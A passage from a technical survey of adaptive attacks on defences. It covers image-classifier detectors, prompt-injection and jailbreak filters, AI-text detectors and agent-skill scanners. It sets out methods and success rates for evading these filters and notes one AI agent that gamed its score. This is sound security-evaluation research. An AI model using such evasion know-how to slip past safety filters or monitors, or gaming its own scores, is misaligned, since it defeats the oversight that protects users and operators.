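A similar detector kept the classifier unchanged and added a separate network that judged whether an image was adversarial. It caught 98% of unaware attacks. An attacker now has to satisfy two networks at once, so Carlini and Wagner merged them into one. Let zᵢ(x) be the classifier's score for class i, m(x) the highest of these scores, and D(x) the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged classifier keeps the N ordinary classes and adds one for flagged images, with the score

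zₙ₊₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) × m(x), where n = N.

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the merged classifier labels the image as flagged. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and an ordinary class wins. An image that the merged classifier puts in a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The existing attack worked on the merged classifier every time. The average distance between the original and the altered image was 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector.

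The exact formula matters because of how the attack searches. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′),

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and ℓ a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. The constant c sets how much the goal counts against the size of the change. If ℓ varies by a factor of thousands during the search, no single c works, and one part of the sum swamps the other. Carlini and Wagner chose their formula to keep the loss on a steady scale. They report that the most obvious loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so a tester can know everything about a detector, aim an attack at it, and still get a misleadingly good result.

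These early detectors were tested on small images, and some failed even against attacks that were not adaptive. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, the two detectors trained on adversarial examples caught 70% of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector only at a false positive rate of 40%.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless. This is called gradient masking, and every image that evaded the detector before may still evade it. Suppose a detector scores images from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50.5. Its developer then rounds the score to a whole number, which changes no verdicts. But a tiny change to an image now almost never changes the score, so the calculated gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient makes no progress, and a static test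 would record a large improvement.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways a defence's design causes this.

| Type | Cause | How an adaptive attacker gets a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step such as rounding has no usable slope, or numerical errors distort it | Run the real step, but calculate the gradient as if a smooth approximation stood in its place |
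| Stochastic gradients | The defence changes the image or the network at random, so each gradient reflects one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of calculations multiplies many slopes together, giving a result near zero or an enormous one | Describe the image by other variables, so that the chain drops out |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh, while staying within each paper's limits on changes to the image. Four of the seven, tested alone, had 0% accuracy on the attacked images.

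The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images until it labels them correctly. One of them kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with what its authors had claimed. Its authors had also run the checks that reveal masked gradients. These checks compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance:

- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
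- An attack that uses the weights should beat one that only sends queries.
- Random changes should not find evading images where a gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should bring it to 100%.

A result that breaks one of these rules suggests that the stronger attack has got stuck.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

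Researchers responded to this criticism by testing defences with adaptive attacks more often. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defences tested this way at almost none in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of every one below the reported figure. Twelve of the thirteen research teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

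One of the thirteen, *The Odds Are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019), is a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches the classifier's scores. Call the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of some other class the lead. In an ordinary image, noise hardly changes the lead. The detector flags an image if noise reduces the lead by more than a threshold:

drop = lead without noise − average lead with noise.

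The numbers below are invented to show how different attacks fare.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack that makes the classifier as confident as possible | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Attack that stops as soon as the label changes | 0.5 | −8 | 8.5 |
| Attack that copies the scores of an ordinary image | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Standard attacks either maximize confidence or make the smallest change that flips the label, and the detector catches both. The paper that introduced the detector also tested an attack meant to be adaptive. This attack averaged over the noise, which made the wrong label more stable, but it still maximized the classifier's confidence. The wrong label's lead over the other labels without noise therefore stayed abnormally high, and the detector still caught most of the images, with a reported detection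 rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. For each image they picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a small change that would give the first image the same scores as the second:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of scores for all classes and x_t the ordinary image. The detection rate fell to 17%. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, did worse at 10%, because ten tests raise more false alarms and so need looser thresholds. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new goal over the noise, the detector caught nothing. It flagged attacks less often than harmless images.

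*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) made a different mistake. Its detector flags an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if a standard attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. The second check catches images that the classifier labels with too much confidence. To evade both checks, the paper's attack minimized a loss that added up four goals. Such an attack may make progress on one goal and neglect the other three, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this had happened.

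Two common versions of the loss for fooling a classifier usually give success rates within a few points of each other, but in the published results they gave 8.5% and 32%, another clue that the attack was faulty. Its code omitted a standard step that keeps all moves the same size. Where the classifier was confident, the gradient could be 100,000 times smaller than where it was undecided, so the attack hardly moved. The detector used the same code to count steps in its second check, which probably weakened the detector as well.

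Tramèr and colleagues replaced the four-part loss with a simple procedure. They first altered an image until the classifier was very confident in a wrong label. Then they blended the altered image x′ with the original x:

blend = α × x′ + (1 − α) × x.

With α near 1, the blend passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary to pass the other check. With a very small α, it is close enough to the boundary, but noise changes its label. Often some value in between passes both checks, and bisection on α finds it quickly. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 with no images flagged, and to below 1% on the much larger ImageNet.

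In both cases the researchers knew their detector perfectly and targeted it, but the loss they optimized did not reliably indicate whether an image would evade detection. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising its value always makes the attack stronger (they maximize losses rather than minimize them). With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may fail. They also advise keeping attacks simple, since it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed.

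An adaptive attack that does only slightly better than a non-adaptive one may be too weak. One defence mixes the input image with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's scores over the mixtures. The defence kept 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored the mixing and about 57% against its creators' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found this gap suspiciously small. When they included the mixing in each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% the same classifier kept without the defence.

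Better attacks do not always reduce a defence's accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences to hold, because its design was simple and its authors "seemed to have done everything right". It has one detector for each class and accepts an image if the detector for the predicted class does. The attack in the original evaluation tried to satisfy the detectors of all the wrong classes at once, although only one has to accept the image. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other, at a false positive rate of 5%. Using twice as many steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much larger drop unlikely, though they note that only a proof could rule it out.

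### What a detection claim implies

These re-evaluations took experts a lot of work. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) shows how to spot an implausible claim without attacking the detector. He proves that a good enough detector would also solve the problem of classifying adversarial examples correctly, which researchers had hoped to avoid by turning to detection.

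The proof concerns a classifier that may either label an image or reject it. Call it robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
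2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it does not reject, and output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, giving an altered image x̂. Any image the search considers is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector either rejects such an image or labels it correctly, so the search can't return a wrong label. The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The classifier therefore outputs the correct label.

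Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by finding the nearest valid message. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at distance ε/2 yields a robust detector at distance ε. Both constructions are far too slow to use, since nobody can search every image near a given one, but neither needs more training data than the original system.

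To use the theorem as a check, Tramèr converts published error rates into a minimum accuracy under attack:

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate).

One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported false positive rate of up to 20% and a miss rate of up to 19% at distance 4, and its classifier mislabeled 5% of ordinary images. These rates imply at least 56% accuracy under attack when the detector can reject inputs, which in turn implies that a slow classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2 exists. The best classifier known at the time reached 10% at that distance. Another detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at distance 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

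Of fourteen published detectors, twelve had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. One team had run adaptive attacks on handwritten digits but allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into another, so the team's high detection rate showed that its attack was weak.

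The check does not prove a claim wrong, because the detector may be a breakthrough, or slow robust classifiers may be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr doubts the second possibility because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier and 37% for a detector that faced changes twice as large.

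The theorem applies only if the threat model limits how far the attacker can move an input, measured by a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour). Prompt filters seldom come with such a limit, and they usually have just two labels, attack and harmless, with no separate option to reject. The theorem therefore gives no figure for a typical filter.

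### Automating the adaptive attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool of the time, runs a fixed set of four attacks. Its developers had tried it on four of the same defences. On two of them, it only partly succeeded, while hand-made attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't handle many detectors.

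A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work of building adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that experts build these attacks from recurring parts, namely a search method, a loss, and a modified copy of the model that is easier to attack. Their program tries combinations of these parts against a given defence. On 24 defences it did about as well as AutoAttack or better, and on ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. They acknowledged that such programs still could not invent a truly new attack.

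Language models can write new attack code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to defeat each one. Of these, 24 were simplified versions written as exercises and 51 were researchers' original code. An agent succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half. In the first version of the study, the best agent got 31 of the 51 original defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a basic one-step attack work on 13, and defeated 11, for a few dollars or less per defence. When a defence masked its gradients, no agent found the right remedy. In the final version, a newer model defeated 30% of the original defences, and several agents together defeated 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

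*Claudini* (2026) has AI agents improve the attack algorithms themselves. An agent receives more than 30 published algorithms with their results, writes a new one, tests it with a fixed amount of computing, and uses the result to plan the next. *Claudini* then tests the algorithms on requests or models that the agent has not worked with. Against an open-weight OpenAI model that operators can use to filter prompts and answers, the agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automatic tuning.

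Only the attack on the filter is fully adaptive, because the agents tested each new algorithm on that filter and revised it based on the results. They developed the algorithms for the injection-resistant model on three unrelated models, so those algorithms are strong generic attacks, even though they optimize each input against the target. They still succeeded every time, but this is better evidence of how weak the earlier algorithms were than of the effect of adaptation.

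The agents had full access to the weights, so these results do not show how well the agents could attack a private filter. They mostly recombined published ideas and did much worse without the library of earlier algorithms. Late in a run, one agent began to game its score, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the attack text. This improved its results on the training request but not on new ones. The researchers could also step in when an agent cheated or got stuck. Still, *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

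The 2020 thesis's claim that an expert must design every adaptive attack by hand no longer holds where an agent can run the defence and measure its own progress. The thesis's no-free-lunch argument applies to fixed tools such as AutoAttack, but not to an agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack. *Claudini* therefore proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum that any new defence should withstand.

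The other claim, that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively, still holds. Although an agent that defeats a defence has shown it can be defeated, agents may also fail for reasons unrelated to security. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, no agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, largely because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked.

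Researchers have also applied automated adaptive testing to defences for AI agents. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences against prompt injection that had kept a static attack's success rate near zero. Its automated attacks succeeded more often than the static attack against four of them.

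## Published and adaptive results for current filters and scanners

Defences for language models have fared much like the image defences of 2017 to 2020. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They later published the work at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

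### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The defences fall into four groups:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material, for example with delimiters, so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, StruQ and MetaSecAlign for prompt injection.
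- Four are stand-alone filters, namely Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the input, and flags the input if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request can't have caused them.

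The four filters, Data Sentinel and MELON are all detectors.

All the attacks repeat one loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient search uses the model's weights to choose which words to replace. They tried it only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, which also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In each session it made five attempts and saw the target's reply and a score after each one. There were 32 sessions per case, and training reinforced whatever had worked.
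- Evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites a selection of them, eight new texts at a time, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search had at most 800 queries.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated attacker can raise its score without achieving anything. Against StruQ, for example, one attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to repeat it but revealed nothing about the defence.

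On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attacks against RPO succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradient search. Reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. StruQ failed in every case. Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no missed attacks, even in tests they considered adaptive. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence.

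They tested the other eight defences on 80 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model, based on Llama 3.3. The table shows how the other seven did when protecting an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
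| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign (own model) | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

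As expected, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had very low attack success rates against the fixed attack and very high ones against the search. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the fixed attack's success rate, from 30% without a defense to 26% and 28%, respectively.

A low attack success rate against fixed attacks may also have little to do with the defence. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, with or without a defence. Testing a filter on that agent with that template could therefore have produced an attack success rate of 0%, even if the filter never flagged anything. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same agent without a defence.

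Knowing MELON's design also helped the attacker. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

### The four filters in detail

The search program received both the filter's verdict and its confidence score after every attempt. Many products don't reveal the score, and these results don't directly show what an attacker would achieve without it.

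Participants in the human competition saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learned whether their injection had worked, but not whether a defence was active. At least one person still succeeded in every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. Only one of the three participants who tried all 29 did better than the program, with 75%. A filter's score evidently helps an attacker, but a large group of motivated people can succeed without it.

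The competition can't show how much each filter helped, because the share of successful submissions depends heavily on how participants used their attempts. They won prizes for shortening texts that already worked, so one breakthrough could lead to a long series of successful submissions. For five of six models, the share was higher with PromptGuard than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, but the filter probably didn't make the injections more effective.

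On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time without a filter and between 71% and 94% of the time with one. On GPT-5 Mini, its success rate was 75% without a filter, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor, 75% with PromptGuard and 81% with Protect AI. PIGuard stopped about three in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and PromptGuard stopped very few. On Gemini, the filters raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is still few for an automated attack.

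PIGuard and Protect AI also blocked much legitimate work. With either filter, the Gemini agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without one. Nasr and colleagues attribute the drop to false positives, although they report completed tasks, not a false positive rate for each item. A loss of this size is plausible for PIGuard because, in Liu's measurements described earlier, it wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo at its default threshold. If a typical task required three outputs and a single false alarm ruined it, the agent would complete only 51% of the tasks it could otherwise do (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The actual figure was 53% (39/74). Protect AI's filter also mistook some of the secrets that the attacker wanted to steal for attacks and removed them, so Nasr and colleagues excluded those injected tasks from the attack success rate against that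 filter.

PIGuard achieved its relatively good result with a false positive rate that few operators would accept, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would do as well at an acceptable rate. Liu's results support this doubt, since PIGuard caught only 2.1% of fixed injections in AgentDojo when its threshold was set to limit false positives to 1%.

Many of the successful injections resembled routine workplace notes and presented the malicious step as part of some procedure, with no obvious command to ignore the user. A filter that reads such a note in isolation has little evidence that it is malicious, and if it flagged the note, it would have to flag many genuine ones too. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful part of a larger defence because they are easy to install and stop some careless or opportunistic attackers.

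### How far these results go

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be defeated. They gave the attackers ample computing power and did not try to minimize its use, so a high success rate is weak evidence of what an attacker with fewer resources would achieve. However, the search usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

They also tested the defences one at a time. They say their attacks worked against several filters combined, but give no separate rates for this.

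The twelve success rates can't be ranked against each other because they don't all measure the same thing. RPO's 98% is for harmful requests on HarmBench, while PIGuard's 71% is for injected tasks on AgentDojo, where the attack has to get past the filter and also make the agent carry out the task. With 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the margin of error on 71% is about 10 points either way. The search also ran only once per scenario, although its results varied a lot between runs. Repeated runs could only have added successes, so the AgentDojo rates are lower bounds.

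### Detection rates before and after adaptation

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, measured how often filters themselves failed, which a success rate for a filter and an agent together does not show. They tested eight defences against prompt injection on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence.

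Three of the eight defences were detectors: Protect AI's filter, a language model prompted for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text contained an attack, and a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so it is high for gibberish.

To evade Protect AI's filter and the yes-or-no detector, Zhan and colleagues added a passage to each injection and optimized it for two goals at once:

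loss = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect.

L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance between them. When the agent and the detector used different tokenizers, the program switched between the two goals at every step.

Protect AI's filter flagged 61% of the original injections. After the injections were adapted to evade detection, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. The yes-or-no detector's rate fell from 34% for Vicuna and 72% for Llama to nearly zero. Unlike the four-part attack on an image detector described earlier, the adaptive attack evaded detection almost completely. It still failed in some cases, mostly because the agent did not carry out the injected task.

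An optimized attack is not necessarily adaptive, as results for the perplexity filter show. The filter flagged none of the original injections, which were ordinary sentences. When Zhan and colleagues optimized the added passage without regard to the filter, the passage was often gibberish, and the filter flagged 65% of the cases. They then switched to a method that produces readable passages, and the filter flagged 1%. A tester who had stopped after the first optimized attack would have concluded that the filter was fairly good against strong attacks.

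The overall success rates reflect both evasion and persuasion, because the optimized passage made the injections more persuasive as well as harder to detect. Without any defence, the original injections worked only 9% of the time on the Llama agent, yet the adaptive attacks exceeded 50% with defences in place. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the detector, and tested only single exchanges. They did not measure how the defences affected harmless inputs, so their detection rates lack the false positive rates needed for a complete comparison.

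### Fixed and adaptive attacks on models that refuse

Safety-trained models filter out some harmful requests themselves by refusing them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models without any outside filter: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and, in a revision, Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

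The fixed attacks disguised each request in six standard ways, such as encodings and role-play templates. Of about 47,000 attempts against each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The adaptive attack was a tree search in which another language model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest based on the target's replies. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

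These percentages overstate the gap between tree search and fixed attacks, because the fixed-attack rates count single prompts, while the tree-search rates count requests. The 80 successful fixed attempts against Opus 4.8 covered at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Measured by request, tree search was therefore at least eight times as successful as the fixed disguises, not fifty times.

Learning from feedback also accounts for only part of the difference. Over half of the successful searches against Fable 5 worked at the first step, when the attacker had little feedback to use. Another attack reworded each request persuasively once, without seeing any reply, and succeeded on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1, compared with 8.8% for tree search. The fixed disguises were well known when these models came out, so much of the other attacks' advantage over them may come from wording that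 was new to the model.

Franco also separates refusing from resisting. The table compares success rates over all attempts with success rates over the attempts that drew a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
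| Persuasive rewording, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasive rewording, attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8 under tree search, but mainly because it returned nothing for nearly half of the prompts. When it did reply, the search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 resisted persuasive rewording far better than the other two models, even on the prompts it replied to.

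An empty reply stops an attack as well as anything else does, so the rates over all attempts are the right ones for estimating harm. But a model can also get a low rate by refusing too much, just as a filter can with a low threshold. Franco used no harmless requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 was selective or merely cautious.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco attacked it with a newer attacker model. The absolute rates also depend on the judges. The strictest judge rated 20% of the adjudicated answers harmful, and the most lenient rated 66.5% harmful. The judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic scorer had flagged, so they couldn't catch harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

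### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote a text have a longer record of such tests. Schools and publishers use these detectors to look for undisclosed AI writing, and the attacker wants machine-written text to pass as human. False positives can lead to accusations against honest writers.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) showed how to train a language model to evade a detector. They had Llama 2, a small model, write two continuations of the same opening, and used the detector's scores to pick the more human-looking one. They repeated this for 10,000 to 30,000 pairs, then trained the model to favour the continuations they had picked, with a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took less than a day, and the attacker needed only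 the detector's scores. The table shows each detector's AUC (0.5 is guessing) on text from the original model and on text from a model trained against that detector.

| Detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
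| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Winston AI (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.20 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector rated machine text as more human than human text. Sapling and GPTZero did not get worse, but GPTZero had been close to chance from the start. The attack also transferred to Originality.ai, which Nicks and colleagues never queried when they trained a model against OpenAI's freely available detector. Originality.ai's AUC on that model's text was 0.69.

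These results are for old models and old versions of the detectors, but later studies with other models found similar drops. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used the same kind of training and reports average losses of 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of text. One detector, MAGE, caught 99% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 5% before the training, and fewer than 20% after it.

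In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a model to paraphrase text so that two detectors would classify it as human-written. They then tested the model against four detectors, including Binoculars and MAGE, which they had not used in training. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of 15,310 human texts.

| Detector | Original AI text | Ordinary paraphrase | Trained paraphrase |
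|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Mean detection rate | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% |

The attacker needs the detectors only during training. Afterwards, the model paraphrases each text once without querying them, so an operator watching for suspicious series of queries would see none.

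But the trained paraphraser often changed the meaning. Its paraphrases averaged 2.6 out of 5 when a model rated how well they preserved the original, compared with 4.1 for ordinary paraphrases. On an automatic test of whether the paraphrase and the original implied each other, they scored 0.32, compared with 0.97. Some of the evasions would therefore be of little use to a student or a spammer. Another attack in the same comparison uses a detector's score to pick the best of four paraphrases. It preserved the meaning almost as well as ordinary paraphrasing, but the mean detection rate was still 21.7%. Evading these detectors without damaging the text is harder than the 2.4% figure suggests.

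One detector withstood the training method of Nicks and colleagues. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tested StyleDetect, which compares a text's writing style with 100 samples from the suspected model. Training a model directly against StyleDetect lowered its AUC only from 0.97 to 0.96, while training against another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, lowered that detector's AUC from 0.65 to 0.35. StyleDetect's advantage came partly from knowing which model to look for, but a detector that used the same 100 samples to compare meaning instead of style reached an AUC of only 0.67 before any attack.

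Rivera Soto and colleagues then looked for the reason and built a better attack. They argue that there is no single human style, so a model trained only to look less like a machine doesn't end up writing like any real person. Their new paraphraser imitates a particular author from a few writing samples and is also trained to avoid detection. On single documents, it evaded every detector they tested, including StyleDetect. A tester who had stopped at the first adaptive attack would have reported a robust detector. The evasion weakened when the detector could examine several documents together, because small differences from human writing add up, which helps a teacher with a term's worth of essays more than a filter that has to judge one message.

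Text can also evade these detectors without any feedback from them. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions, as human. They turned a base model into a paraphraser without consulting any detector, and repeated paraphrasing made text look more human to both detectors. They suspect that the detectors mainly recognise traces of instruction training rather than machine writing in general.

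A commercial rewriting service had a similar effect in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). After rewriting, Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04. Pangram and GPTZero also agreed less on which recent texts looked more machine-written, with their rank correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.19. A school that used the second detector to confirm the first would have gained little. The service's methods are secret, and its developers may well have tuned it against these detectors.

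Rewriting doesn't always help the attacker. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly paraphrased text from ChatGPT, and none of the detectors had a lower AUC afterwards. The paraphraser had apparently added traces of its own. Heavier rewriting lowered the detectors' scores, but many texts ended up near the threshold rather than clearly on the human side. A static test with such paraphrases could make a detector look robust to paraphrasing in general.

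### Scanners of agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that gives an AI agent a new ability, such as formatting documents. Anyone can publish one on a marketplace, and an agent that installs it may run its scripts with access to the user's files and passwords. Scanners check skills before installation by searching the files for suspicious patterns, using a language model to judge whether the skill is safe, or both.

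*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scanners on 1,613 malicious skills from a real marketplace. The attacker could read each scanner's rules and rescan a skill after every change, but had to keep the malicious behaviour intact. The attacker disguised the skills by either rewriting or repackaging them. Success rates were measured only on skills that the scanner had flagged before they were disguised. Repackaging got at least 90% of these skills past each scanner. Rewriting got more than 80% past most of the scanners that use fixed rules, and 67.7% past the most resistant of these scanners.

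In the most direct comparison, Cisco's scanner flagged 98.6% of a separate set of 622 real malicious skills in their original form, 10.1% after rewriting and 9.6% after repackaging. On an artificial benchmark, it flagged 24% of repackaged malicious skills and 30% of repackaged harmless ones, so its verdict no longer helped tell them apart.

An older disguise that Ji and colleagues had not designed for these scanners did much worse. It did not reduce the number of warnings from any of the eight scanners, and it raised Cisco's detection rate on the artificial benchmark from 64% to 84.7%. A change made without regard to the detector can make an attack easier to catch, as also happened with the light paraphrases of ChatGPT's text.

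*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares several scanners on ordinary malicious skills and on four sets of disguised ones. Two of the disguised sets use the disguises that Ji and colleagues developed. The table gives detection rates for four of the scanners, with the false positive rate on the ordinary set in brackets.

| Scanner | Ordinary skills | POISE | Rewritten | Repackaged | VulMask-style |
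|---|---|---|---|---|---|
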